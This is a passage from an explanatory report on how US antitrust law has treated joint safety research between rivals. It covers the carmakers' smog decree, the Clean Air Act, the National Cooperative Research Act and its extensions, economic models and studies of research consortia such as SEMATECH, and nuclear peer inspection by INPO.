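The rest became much looser. The new text dropped the ban on exchanging confidential technology and stated that an otherwise lawful agreement for joint research would not violate the judgment. The carmakers could again file joint statements with regulators without also filing their own. They still could not promise one another to stay silent, so a company that disagreed with the joint position was free to say so, though nothing obliged it to.

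The judgment allowed four practices from the old programme if the companies sent the Justice Department a copy of each agreement. They could agree to license one another's future patents, to restrict publicity about their research, to value outsiders' patents jointly, or to insist that one buyer's patent terms be open to others. Unlike firms that request a business review letter, they could not count on an answer, and the Department could still sue over an agreement it had received without comment. They did not have to report deals with carmakers that had no more than 2 per cent of world production. The whole judgment was to expire after five years, in November 1987.

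The judgment gives no reason for the change beyond the standard declaration that it was in the public interest, but its terms suggest how the government's thinking had moved. In 1969 the Department had treated shared research and a common launch date as parts of one conspiracy. By 1982 it would accept the research but still wanted a court order against the common date. Congress took a similar view of joint research in 1984. Nader, however, thought that the Reagan administration had simply let the companies go and that nobody in government then checked whether they had returned to their old habits.

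### Did ending the cooperation speed up pollution control?

Cars became far cleaner in the decade after the decree, but the decree could have affected hardly any of them by itself, because Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act only fourteen months later, at the end of 1970. The 1970 models were already on sale when the court entered the decree in October 1969. If the companies kept to the timetable of their December 1968 meeting, they settled the emission controls for the 1971 models within weeks of the decree, and those for the 1972 models just as the new law passed.

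The Act's deadlines were much harder to ignore than the decree. It required cuts of 90 per cent in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975, and in oxides of nitrogen by 1976. Congress relied on government data showing that cuts of that size, or slightly larger, were needed to protect public health. According to the record of a later U.S. Senate hearing, officials had first developed the data to support an agreement reached with the carmakers at a White House meeting in 1969. The government was therefore seeking a joint commitment from the industry in the same year that it sued over such commitments.

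Nobody yet knew how to meet the limits. In 1973 TIME described the law as a brave attempt "to legislate into being technology that did not exist". The carmakers said the limits were still technically out of reach, while environmentalists warned that without a firm deadline Detroit would stall indefinitely. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, gave the industry one more year to meet the full limits and set interim standards in the meantime.

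Carmakers fitted new equipment when the standards took effect. Almost all of them added oxidation catalysts, which burn off leftover hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, in 1975. Three-way catalysts, which also remove oxides of nitrogen, followed between 1979 and 1981. A study published by the California Air Resources Board concludes that the standards led directly to both, and describes the equipment as costly. Rivalry alone seems unlikely to have made so many companies take on the same expense in the same year.

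Differences between states also suggest that the decree was not the main force behind cleaner cars. California could set stricter limits than other states, but the decree applied nationwide. In a 1977 Senate debate, opponents of a bill to loosen the Clean Air Act put a fact sheet into the Congressional Record. It stated that several 1977 models built for California already met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits proposed for the whole country in 1979. The fact sheet was advocacy, but it cited the EPA's test. If the decree had been the main force, the companies would have had as much reason to sell those cleaner cars in other states.

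Work on some of the technology had also begun before the decree. The reports on the association's list include a May 1969 GM paper on how a catalytic converter performed with unleaded petrol, and Ford's comments on it from a few days later. Regulation had begun even earlier, and according to Ate Up With Motor, federal rules grew out of those California adopted in the 1960s. These facts don't show how quickly the companies would have moved without the decree, but they make it harder to credit the decree with starting the work.

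The best evidence in the decree's favour comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, who told Real in 1973 that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy" over pollution controls. The admission hurt their case, which makes it more believable. But it also supported their claim that the companies had been slow only because they had conspired. Every carmaker was also racing to meet the same federal deadline at the time, so the deadline, rather than the decree, could have caused the competition.

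The decree and the deadlines may have worked together. The Act could force progress only if the government knew what was possible, and the ban on joint positions meant that each company had to make its own case for a delay. This produced little open disagreement in 1973, since TIME could still report a single view from "automakers". The ban would have mattered more if one carmaker had been well ahead of the others.

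It is even harder to tell what happened after the decree expired. Nader quotes a May 1999 *New York Times* report by Keith Bradsher, in which some car executives said that until recently the Detroit companies had "a gentleman's agreement" not to compete on environmental issues. If they were right, the companies had returned to their old policy or never fully abandoned it. Bradsher did not name the executives, and Nader does not say when the understanding began. Even without an agreement, the companies would have behaved in much the same way if each saw no profit in exceeding the legal limits.

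Nader saw a similar danger in the Clean Car Initiative, a partnership on fuel efficiency that the Clinton administration and the three big carmakers had begun in 1993. He argued that it gave the companies an excuse to resist new rules, and that virtually nothing had changed after six years and a promised $1 billion of public money. However, the programme dealt with fuel use, and Nader had criticised the industry for more than thirty years.

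Bradsher reported that Ford had broken with the understanding in early 1998 by repeatedly going beyond what federal rules required. In 1999 it announced that, starting that autumn, its full-size pickup trucks would meet the pollution limits for cars, although the law still allowed them to emit two and a half times as much. Executives at the other companies were annoyed, much as Ford's president had been with Chrysler in 1964.

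## The National Cooperative Research Act, 1984 to 2004

In September 1983, less than a year after the court loosened the carmakers' decree, President Ronald Reagan proposed to reduce the antitrust risk of joint research for every industry. His main concern was foreign competition. In *Statement on Proposed Legislation To Improve Industrial Productivity and Competitiveness*, Reagan (1983) granted that rivalry between independent firms generally serves the economy best. But he thought American companies had to cooperate in developing technology to compete abroad, because joint ventures spread the cost and risk of research.

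Congress was particularly worried about Japan, whose government had organised joint research among the country's largest chip makers in 1976. A legislative history of the Act, IPMall's *Consolidated Legislative Intellectual Property (CLIP) 1969-1988*, lists a hearing on Japanese technological advances.

### Why treble damages mattered

Reagan thought some courts might overlook the benefits of joint research, though he did not claim that the antitrust laws forbade useful projects. He also thought treble damages made the risk of a court's mistake needlessly large. Suppose, hypothetically, that a joint project would save a company $10 million, but its lawyers see a 5% chance of losing a suit over $80 million of proven losses. Treble damages would raise the expected cost of the suit from $4 million to $12 million, which is more than the project would save, so the company would drop it.

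In his statement, Reagan named no court that had condemned a useful research venture and no project that a company had abandoned. Company lawyers had some reason to worry, since dozens of states and cities had sued the carmakers over the smog programme. Those plaintiffs lost, but the carmakers were still defending themselves in 1976, seven years after the government's suit.

The House passed its version of the Act by 417 votes to 0 on 1 May 1984 (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 593* (1984)), and the Senate passed its own by 97 to 0 on 31 July (Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 580* (1984)). Reagan had also wanted changes to patent and copyright law, and the Senate's bill dealt with intellectual property, but the law that took effect on 11 October 1984 covers only joint research. It doesn't mention safety, and a venture can qualify without serving a public purpose.

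### How a venture gets protection

Under the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, two or more firms qualify as a joint research and development venture if they work together to study something systematically, develop or test basic engineering techniques, build and test prototypes, or collect and exchange research information. They may run a shared laboratory, keep the results private, and patent and license them. They do not need to set up a separate company or ask permission. The act does not cap their combined market share, so every manufacturer in an industry can join the same venture. Felstead thinks the definition is broad enough to cover well-drafted safety projects between AI developers.

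A qualifying venture gets some protection automatically. Courts may not treat it as per se illegal under federal antitrust law or similar state laws. They must apply the rule of reason and consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", including competition in research. That wording leaves intact the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on the engineers' bidding ban. Members can argue that joint testing brings a better product to market sooner, but they still can't argue that buyers are safer when firms compete less.

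The Act also changed the rules on legal fees. In an ordinary antitrust suit, a plaintiff who wins recovers legal fees from the defendant, but a defendant who wins usually pays its own. The Act kept the plaintiff's right and let a venture that wins recover its fees too, if the claim was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith" or the plaintiff behaved that way during the case. The change discourages nuisance suits more than serious ones.

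To escape treble damages, a venture has to notify the government. Suppose that the two makers of gas heaters sign an agreement on 1 March to develop their shut-off device together:

1. They have 90 days, until 30 May, to send a written notification to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission at the same time. It must identify the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives. One company can file for both.
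2. They file on 15 May. One of the agencies must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, within 30 days, by 14 June. The notice names the companies and describes their field in general terms, perhaps as leak detection in domestic heaters. The companies see it beforehand and can withdraw the notification until it appears.
3. The notice appears on 10 June, and the limit on damages takes effect that day. If the agencies had missed their deadline, the limit would have taken effect anyway once the 30 days were over.
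4. A third manufacturer joins on 1 September. The venture has until 30 November to report the change, or it loses the limit.

Whether a customer can claim treble damages depends more on the date of the lawsuit than on the date of the conduct. A customer who sues on 1 June can still claim them, but one who sues on 11 June can recover only actual losses, even for something the companies did in April, as long as the conduct falls within the scope of the notification.

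If customers prove a loss of $40 million, the companies owe that sum instead of $120 million, plus interest and the customers' legal costs. Interest normally runs from the first date for which the customers can show an injury until the judgment. At 5 per cent simple interest, eight years would add $16 million, for a total of $56 million before legal costs. The Act therefore saves the companies a great deal, but less the longer a case takes.

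Neither agency approves ventures through this process, so a notification gives firms less information about their legal position than a business review letter does. The government can still investigate a notified venture and sue. Neither side in a later antitrust case can use the agencies' response to a notification as evidence of whether the venture broke the law.

The public also learns little, because the rest of the filing is exempt from freedom of information requests. The agencies themselves may not see the members' contract, because the Act requires only a description of the venture. The carmakers' 1982 judgment was stricter, requiring them to send the Justice Department copies of certain agreements. The number of *Federal Register* notices is an unreliable measure of joint research, since firms can cooperate without filing and a single venture whose membership keeps changing may produce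 many notices.

### What the Act leaves out

The 1984 text excluded certain activities from the definition of a research venture:

- exchanges between competitors about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the research reasonably requires them;
- agreements that restrict, require or otherwise involve the production or marketing of members' products;
- agreements that restrict or require the sale, licensing or sharing of inventions made outside the venture;
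- agreements that restrict or require members' participation in other research.

The last two exclusions do not apply when members reasonably need such limits to prevent misappropriation of the venture's results or of confidential information that a member has contributed. For example, a venture could stop members from taking its unpublished findings to a rival project.

Ordinary antitrust law applies to an excluded activity, so the activity is not automatically illegal, but it is exposed to treble damages and possibly per se treatment. The joint research conducted alongside it appears to keep its protection.

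These exclusions fit the economics of the gas heaters fairly well. The Act protects a contract to split the cost of a joint project, but not the riskier promises to hand over a firm's own discoveries or to wait until everyone is ready. Each firm can also still do its own research, so its partners have to worry that it will finish first.

The exclusions cannot stop firms from doing less research. If both heater makers would prefer that the device never existed, they can put a few engineers on the joint project and do nothing on their own. They don't have to make a forbidden promise if each trusts the other to do the same. The Act does not require a venture to spend a minimum amount, meet a deadline or report its progress. A plaintiff could still challenge the arrangement under the rule of reason, but would have to show that it harmed competition in research.

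The Act also excludes some agreements that would speed the adoption of safety devices. An agreement to put a safety device on every heater by a certain date "requires" marketing, so it is excluded just as an agreement to delay would be. In his 1961 ultimatum, Ribicoff demanded this kind of promise from the carmakers.

### Would the smog programme have qualified?

Much of the carmakers' programme would have met the definition if the Act had existed in 1955. The table applies the 1984 text to what the companies did or allegedly did.

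| Conduct | Under the 1984 Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring traffic and exhaust together | Protected | It is systematic study |
| Exchanging technical data on smog devices | Protected | It is an exchange of research information |
| Licensing one another's patents free of charge | Protected for joint inventions, probably not for others | A venture cannot require members to share inventions made outside it |
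| Publishing development data only with everyone's consent | Protected for joint results, probably not for a company's own | Members may keep joint results private |
| Appraising outsiders' patents together and demanding equal terms | Probably excluded | It concerns inventions made outside the venture |
| Launching devices on a common date | Excluded | It restricts marketing |

The patents are the hardest part to classify. The carmakers could have argued that all their work on smog devices belonged to one joint programme, making every patent a joint invention. Chrysler's persistence with its own approach would have weakened that argument. The classification might not have mattered much, because Judge Real thought the patent agreement was lawful under ordinary antitrust law.

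The Act would not have protected the carmakers from the government's suit. The Justice Department wanted an order to stop the conduct, and the Act's limit on damages does not affect such orders. Its guarantee of review under the rule of reason would have covered the shared research, but the government's strongest evidence concerned the common date.

Registration might have made the programme more open. The companies would have had to name all the signatories of the 1955 agreement and describe its objectives, so the Justice Department would have known about the programme a decade before Los Angeles County asked for an investigation. But the companies could easily have left the engineering committee's 1958 policy on launch dates out of the filing. The filing would then not have limited damages in a suit over that policy, since the limit applies only to conduct within the scope of the notification.

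Firms that violate an antitrust decree lose the Act's limit on damages for that conduct, but only if the court issued the decree after the Act took effect. The judgment that bound the carmakers dated from 1982, so violating it would not by itself have removed the limit. This made little practical difference, because the Act did not cover the main conduct that the judgment still banned, such as agreeing on installation dates.

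### Joint production from 1993

The 1984 Act covered prototypes but not production. Two companies could develop a safety valve together under its protection, but if they then built a plant to make it, the plant fell under ordinary antitrust law. Congress extended the Act to production in June 1993 through the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, whose findings describe innovation and "its profitable commercialization" as critical to raising living standards and competing in world markets (U.S. Congress, 1993). Clinton thanked the Justice Department for its work on the bill in *Remarks on Signing the National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993).

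The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) renamed the law and lengthened its list of exclusions. Members cannot use the Act to divide markets or to limit production outside the venture. The Act also does not protect a joint venture that makes existing products in existing factories, because that would amount to a merger of the members' output, but members can use an old factory for a new product or technology.

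To qualify for the limit on damages, a production venture must also have its main facilities in the United States. Any foreign company that controls a member must come from a country whose law treats American firms in production ventures as well as it treats its own. A venture whose main plant is in Mexico would lose the limit but keep the rule of reason. When courts define a market, they must also consider worldwide capacity where appropriate, which makes an American venture's share smaller if foreign factories could supply the same buyers.

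Joint production weakens one of the Act's safeguards. Suppose the two heater makers build a plant for their shut-off valve and share its output, as the Act allows. Both companies then get the valve at about the same time, so neither can gain much of a lead, even though they have made no promise about launch dates. This may be acceptable for an expensive part that neither could afford to make alone. But if each could have built its own plant, the joint one removes the competition that might have brought the valve to market sooner.

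Congress also ordered the Attorney General to report annually on the Act. The reports' purpose, as stated in the 1993 law, was to describe the Act's effect on American competitiveness in key technologies. It did not include assessing whether the products became safer.

### Standards bodies from 2004

Companies often cooperate on safety by writing technical standards, such as how strong a helmet must be or how quickly a valve must close. In June 2004 the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act extended the rule of reason and the limit on damages to the bodies that write voluntary standards. A body qualifies if its procedures are open, balance the interests involved, and provide for due process, appeals and consensus. It must notify the two agencies within 90 days of starting work on a standard and send documents that show the nature and scope of the work.

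Standards bodies face a shorter list of exclusions than joint ventures do. The Act does not protect their agreements to fix prices or divide markets, or their exchanges of commercial information that the standard does not need. The list has no general exclusion for restrictions on production or marketing, probably because every standard favours some products over others. For example, a voluntary standard that calls for a shut-off valve puts pressure on companies to stop selling heaters without one.

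The protection covers only the standards body. The law excludes participants from its definition of such a body, and outside participants remain liable if their business is likely to benefit directly from the work. If heater makers use a committee to keep a rival's better valve out of the standard, the body may owe only actual damages if it has notified the agencies, but the companies behind the scheme can still owe three times the loss. A company therefore gains no direct protection by sending an engineer to a safety committee. It can limit its damages for related research only by registering a joint venture of its own.

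## What economists predicted and measured about joint research

Congress passed the 1984 Act in the belief that firms would get more from research if they did it together. In 1988, two economists in Belgium published a model in which cooperation raises research if rivals can easily benefit from one another's results and lowers it if they cannot. Other economists have since compared the spending, patents and market shares of firms that joined research ventures with those of firms that stayed out. None of them measured safety, so their results apply to safety work only by analogy.

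### A model of two rivals

In the model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, two firms make the same product. They first decide how much research to do. Then, knowing both decisions, they choose how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit, and part of the saving reaches the rival without payment. The model needs six quantities:

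- *a* is the price at which buyers would buy nothing, and *b* is the amount by which the price falls for each extra unit on sale.
- *A* is the cost of making one unit before any research.
- *x* is a firm's research, measured by how much it lowers that firm's own unit cost.
- β is the spillover, the share of that saving that also reaches the rival. It lies between 0 and 1.
- γ sets the cost of research. A programme of size *x* costs γx²/2, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.

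If firm 1 does x₁ of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost is A − x₁ − βx₂. Each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. Firm 1 then makes

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The firms can work this out in advance, so they choose their research with its effect on output in mind. If each firm decides separately, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

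If they set their research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete on output, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β. The term 2 − β comes from the effect of a firm's research on its own output, which is all a firm deciding alone considers. Partners also count the effect on each other's output, 2β − 1, and the two terms add up to 1 + β.

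In this example, a product costs $50 a unit to make and nobody would buy it at $60, so a − A is 10. The example also uses b = 1 and γ = 2. The table gives the results for a low and a high spillover.

| Spillover (β) | What the firms decide together | Research per firm | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nothing | 2.63 | 8.77 |
| 0.2 | Research | 1.59 | 7.94 |
| 0.2 | Research and output | 1.83 | 6.10 |
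| 0.8 | Nothing | 1.75 | 8.77 |
| 0.8 | Research | 3.13 | 10.42 |
| 0.8 | Research and output | 3.78 | 8.40 |

When the spillover is 0.2, firms that decide jointly each do two-fifths less research, and buyers get less of the product at a higher price. When it is 0.8, deciding jointly raises research by more than three-quarters, and output rises too.

The order reverses at exactly 0.5, whatever the other numbers are, because a firm's research affects its rival in two opposite ways. It lowers the firm's own costs, so the firm expands and takes sales from the rival, but it also gives the rival a share β of the saving. In this model, a fall in a firm's own costs raises its output twice as much as an equal fall in its competitor's costs reduces it, so a rival that receives half the saving comes out even. When the share is below half, the research hurts the rival, and partners who care about their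 combined profit agree to do less than either would alone. When it is above half, the research helps the rival, and they agree to do more.

In the gas heater example, the spillover was close to 1 when a rival could copy the device at once and close to 0 when copying took years.

### What changes if the firms also agree on output

Firms that fix their output as well as their research do more research than firms that cooperate on research alone, at any spillover. The formula becomes

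x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4bγ − (1 + β)²]

With less competition in selling, the firms keep more of what their research earns, which makes research more profitable. Buyers are still worse off because the colluding firms produce less. At a spillover of 0.2, they produce 6.10 units, compared with 6.67 for two competing firms that do no research. Even at 0.8, where their research is the highest in the table, they sell less than firms that cooperate on nothing.

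D'Aspremont and Jacquemin ranked the arrangements wrongly for small spillovers in their 1988 article because they had reversed an inequality. In an erratum (1990), they explained that when the spillover is 0.4 or less, firms do the most research if they decide everything separately. Firms that collude on both research and output do more research than firms that decide separately only when the spillover is above about 0.41.

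No arrangement reaches the level of research that would be best for the firms and their buyers together, which is 4.69 per firm at a spillover of 0.2 and far higher at 0.8. Cooperation on research alone can move the firms closer to that level or further from it. Defenders of an industry-wide launch date could find some support in the model, since firms that agree on sales have more reason to invest. But the model also predicts that buyers end up with less of the product.

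D'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their analysis "very partial". Their model has only two firms and assumes that research always succeeds. It also leaves out how long research takes, so it predicts how much research firms do but not how soon a product appears, and it doesn't cover firms racing to finish first.

### Sharing results without deciding together

Research partners usually set budgets and also share their findings, which raises the spillover between them. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 paper by the University of Texas economists Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang, summarises the later theory. In that theory, when partners share everything they find, useful research rises if they also commit to a joint level of funding but falls if each still decides how much to contribute, because each can rely on research the others fund.

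In the example above, suppose two firms with a spillover of 0.2 agree to pool all their results, which raises the spillover to 1. If each firm still chooses its own level of research, it does 1.43 instead of 2.63. Including the benefit from the other firm's research, its unit cost falls by 2.86, compared with 3.16 before the agreement. If the firms also set their research levels together, each does 4, and unit costs fall by 8.

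The carmakers' 1955 agreement pooled patents and data, but the terms Judge Real quoted did not commit any of them to a budget. The model would predict less research from each company, even without a secret policy on launch dates.

The 1984 Act protects joint funding of a project but not promises about members' other research. It therefore does not protect the most harmful agreement in the model, in which firms with low spillovers agree to cut back all their research. It also does not protect some of the most useful agreements, in which firms with high spillovers each promise to do more research.

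### SEMATECH and the spending of American chip makers

SEMATECH was the most prominent American research consortium formed after the Act. Fourteen chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 because they were losing sales to Japanese rivals. The Defense Department paid about half of SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million. Each member contributed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also sent engineers to the consortium's plant in Austin, Texas, for six to thirty months. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it placed no limit on what its members researched on their own.

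Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, then at the University of Chicago, gave two possible reasons for such a body in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996). The members may have wanted to commit one another to research whose results spread easily to competitors, which each would otherwise leave to the others. Their total research spending should then have risen, by at most the 1 per cent of sales they paid in dues. Or they may have wanted to stop all fourteen members paying separately for the same work, and spending should then have fallen.

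Irwin and Klenow compared six of the members with 65 other American firms classed as chip makers, using company accounts from 1970 to 1993. They allowed for each firm's usual level of spending, its age and the industry's good and bad years. Members spent less on research than the comparison predicted, by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. At the middle of that range, the consortium cut research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of what all the firms in the sample spent.

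Lower research spending does not necessarily mean slower progress. If the fourteen members were of equal size, their dues and the matching government money would have paid for joint research worth 28 per cent of one member's sales. Each member paid 1 per cent of its sales for access to all of it. By Irwin and Klenow's formula, a member could cut its total research spending, dues included, by 1.4 per cent of sales and lose nothing if each pooled dollar replaced only about 9 cents of its own research. They concluded that the members had probably learned the same things for less money. They also tried to measure productivity directly, but growth in output per worker varied too much from year to year to show any effect. Their study therefore leaves open whether the consortium made chip technology advance faster.

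Another limitation, which Irwin and Klenow acknowledged, is that they could measure members only against non-members. If SEMATECH changed what non-members spent, the estimate would combine its effects on both groups. The members also had not joined at random.

### A second look at the same data

When Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data, they could not reproduce many of the published figures. The labels on two sets of results had been swapped, and one estimate was a hundred times too large. With every firm counted equally, membership had lowered research spending by 0.01 per cent of sales, not 1.04 per cent. The estimate that gave large firms more weight was still 1.53 per cent. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms did not make chips.

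Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five more years of data, up to 1998, but the larger sample gave less consistent estimates. With every firm counted equally, the estimated effect of membership on research spending ranged from a rise of 1.2 per cent of sales to a fall of 6.5 per cent, depending on which kinds of chip firm they included. They thought the data, to the extent it could be trusted, suggested a modest reduction in members' spending. They blamed the inconsistency on the method, which assumes that each firm spends a steady share of its sales relative to the industry.

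They disagreed even more with the conclusion that savings on duplicate work explained the result. In the Belgian model, firms that commit to joint research can spend less if spillovers are small. But sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two firms each need a $30 million preliminary project before they can start a $20 million project of their own, which would bring in $45 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million to earn $45 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary project, each spends $35 million to earn $45 million, and their total research spending rises from zero to $70 million.

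Much safety work is preliminary in that sense. The carmakers, for example, needed a standard driving test before any of them could judge a smog device. A joint test method may cost little and make several private projects worthwhile, and a study that treats joint and private research as substitutes will leave out this benefit.

After federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, the remaining members paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang thought the only certain finding about the consortium was that a substantial share of its members must have considered it worth the price. Intel, which paid dues of about $17 million a year, believed that membership had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better production. But three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from developing processes for advanced chips to giving grants to equipment makers.

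SEMATECH's stated aims included speed, and a plan adopted in 1992 called for much shorter gaps between generations of chip technology. Flamm and Wang noticed that when research spending jumped across the industry in 1998, SEMATECH members' spending rose less. They speculated, though nobody has tested the idea, that several years of faster joint development had let members hold back on spending while other firms paid to catch up.

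SEMATECH's early rules also show that a consortium can slow the spread of its own results. To reward members for paying, the by-laws barred equipment makers from selling tools developed with SEMATECH's help to outsiders for a year. Outsiders protested, and the consortium suspended the rule in late 1991, though members could still get new tools six to nine months early. A head start is a sensible reward in chip making, but if the tool were a safety device, the same rule would leave the outsiders' customers without it during the delay.

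### Japanese consortia and the patents they produced

Japan offers a much larger sample. For *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara collected data on nearly every government-supported joint project between companies in Japan from 1980 to 1992, and had enough information to analyse about 145 of them. They counted each firm's patents in the technology its consortium was working on, before, during and after the project, and compared the members with similar firms that had not joined.

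Members patented more. The simpler comparisons showed large gains, but they also showed members well ahead in the year the consortium began, too early for joint research to have produced much. The government probably chose fields and firms that were already doing well. In the strictest comparison, which measured each firm only against its own record in that field, membership raised patents in the United States by about 5 per cent. Japanese firms tended to apply for American patents only on their more promising ideas, so these are a better measure than a simple count of Japanese patents.

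Members' lead shrank between about the fourth and eighth years, when most consortia were finishing, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected the cause was a government rule that gave patents from many of the projects to the consortium instead of the firm that made the discovery. A firm with a useful idea had a reason to wait until the project closed and then patent the idea alone. The pattern could also mean that firms needed a few years to build on what they had learned.

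If the government's patent rule was the cause, compulsory sharing delayed inventions. A consortium can avoid this by letting members keep some reward for their contributions, but the reward limits how quickly everyone else benefits.

Some consortia did much better than others. Branstetter and Sakakibara had three findings that bear on the theory:

- Members gained more when they already worked on similar technologies, as shown by their earlier patents. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.2 in similarity went with roughly a quarter more American patents. Similar firms can use each other's results more easily, so this fits the prediction about spillovers.
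- Members that sold competing products seemed to gain less, but the effect disappeared in the strictest comparison.
- Consortia did better when their members, in a survey, described the work as basic research.

The size of a consortium's budget made little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara thought the consortium's design mattered more, though they warned that errors in their spending data could also explain the budget result.

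Their sample is a poor guide to joint research between direct competitors, such as carmakers that sell to the same buyers, because Japanese officials often brought together firms that did not compete directly and chose them for their complementary skills. The government also subsidised the projects. Members often ran parallel programmes of their own when an idea looked commercially promising, so some of the gain may come from rivalry that the consortium left in place.

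Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that participating firms often spent more on research and also got more out of it. SEMATECH's members seem to have spent less. The theory allows for either result, but together they rule out any general claim that joint research makes firms do more research or less.

### Did registered ventures help firms collude?

Research partners meet regularly and learn about each other's plans, which could help them keep prices up. Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts looked for evidence of this in ventures from 1985 to 1999, using the notices that ventures file under the 1984 Act.

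*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) tested for collusion using market shares rather than prices, because a high price can also reflect a better product. If four firms each sell 25 units and two of them form a joint venture, the partners start with half the market. If the venture lowers their costs, they sell more and their share rises. If they use it to collude, they sell less to push up the price, perhaps 20 units each. The other two firms respond to the higher price by expanding to 27 units each, and the partners' share falls to about 43 per cent. In the paper's model, consumers lose if and only if the partners' share falls.

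The study accounted for firms' choices about whether to join a venture and how much to spend on research. It found signs of collusion where direct competitors belonged to large networks of ventures linked by shared members. One plausible reason is that firms that deal with each other in many projects have more to lose by breaking an understanding in any of them.

The test works only if firms outside the venture can expand. If every producer in a market joins, their combined share cannot fall, however much they collude. An industry-wide safety programme comes close to that situation, as did the four American carmakers in the 1950s, when they faced only limited competition from imports.

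*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, by Eric Helland and Michelle Sovinsky, uses a 1993 policy change to test whether firms join research ventures partly to collude. That year the Justice Department made its leniency policy more generous, so that the first member of a cartel to confess could count on escaping prosecution. This made collusion riskier but left the value of joint research unchanged, so it should not have affected firms that joined ventures only for the research. Helland and Sovinsky found that firms became less likely to join, which suggests that some had joined partly to collude. Their approach assumes that nothing else changed the appeal of ventures at about that time. Congress did extend the Act to joint production in the same year, but that should have made ventures more attractive, so it cannot easily explain a fall.

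Neither study shows that research suffered. In the Belgian model, firms that collude on output do more research than firms that cooperate on research alone. The studies are better evidence that joint research can harm buyers by raising prices than that it slows new technology. They also support the Act's limits on protection, which exclude exchanges about prices and sales that the research does not need.

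### Does safety research spill over more or less?

The measures in these studies would have missed most of what the government accused the carmakers of doing. Crankcase ventilation was decades old when the industry adopted it, so fitting it a year late would not have changed patent counts and might not have changed research budgets. If every carmaker waited, none would have lost market share to another. Researchers using any of these measures could have judged the smog programme a success even if the companies had agreed to hold back every device.

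The theory still offers some guidance if one can judge how easily safety research benefits rivals. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected general research to spill over more than work on a particular product, and standardised products to make results easier to reuse. By that reasoning, research on how to measure a danger should spill over widely. GM's 1959 measurements of crankcase gas, for example, were useful to every carmaker that heard of them. Joint research should therefore increase effort on measurement, which is consistent with the Japanese results on basic research.

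Other safety work may hardly spill over. Chrysler's exhaust package relied on adjustments to its own engines, so a rival would have had to repeat much of that work on different ones. In chip making, *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) estimated that most production knowledge stays inside the firm, though a significant part leaks out. A single safety programme can therefore include some tasks that firms should do together and others they should do separately.

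Regulation can change these predictions, which depend on whether one firm's research raises or lowers its rival's profit. In the model, the spillover determines this only because there is no regulator. Under California's 1960 law, a carmaker that won approval for a good device could help impose a cost on all the others, even if it gave them the patent for free. Partners maximising their combined profit would then have cut back their research, however easily the results could spread. If the law had instead rewarded early compliance across the industry, the same partners would have had a reason to speed up.

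Safety also benefits people who never buy the product. Branstetter and Sakakibara note that economists can treat a better product as a cheaper one, since the buyer gets more for the same money. That works for a heater that doesn't leak, because it protects the buyer, but it doesn't work well for cleaner car exhaust, which also benefits people who didn't buy the car. If no buyer would pay for cleaner air and no rule required it, research on smog would earn companies nothing, whether they decided on it separately or together. Economists who study joint environmental commitments have therefore had to include buyers who care about the environment in their models, which bear on the clean-car agreements.

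## Shared safety information in nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity

The theory of joint research favours cooperation between rivals to measure a danger. Nuclear operators, airlines and companies that defend computer networks have done something similar for years by exchanging reports of accidents, near misses and attacks. Nuclear operators also inspect one another's plants. These arrangements concern how companies run existing plants, aircraft and networks, so they are weak evidence about how fast anyone would invent a new safety device. They are better evidence about whether companies can share safety information without agreeing to hold products back.

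### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of chief executives from the companies it inspects.

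The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied the institute as a possible model for offshore drilling. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the commission describes teams of about twenty people that visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. On site they examined maintenance, training and engineering, and watched the operators respond to simulated emergencies.

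Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At the institute's annual conference, its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all attendees, the institute named only the plants that got a 1.

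The nuclear executives learned exactly who was behind, and some lent staff to the weaker plants, whereas the carmakers' single announcement date for smog devices had hidden which company was ahead.

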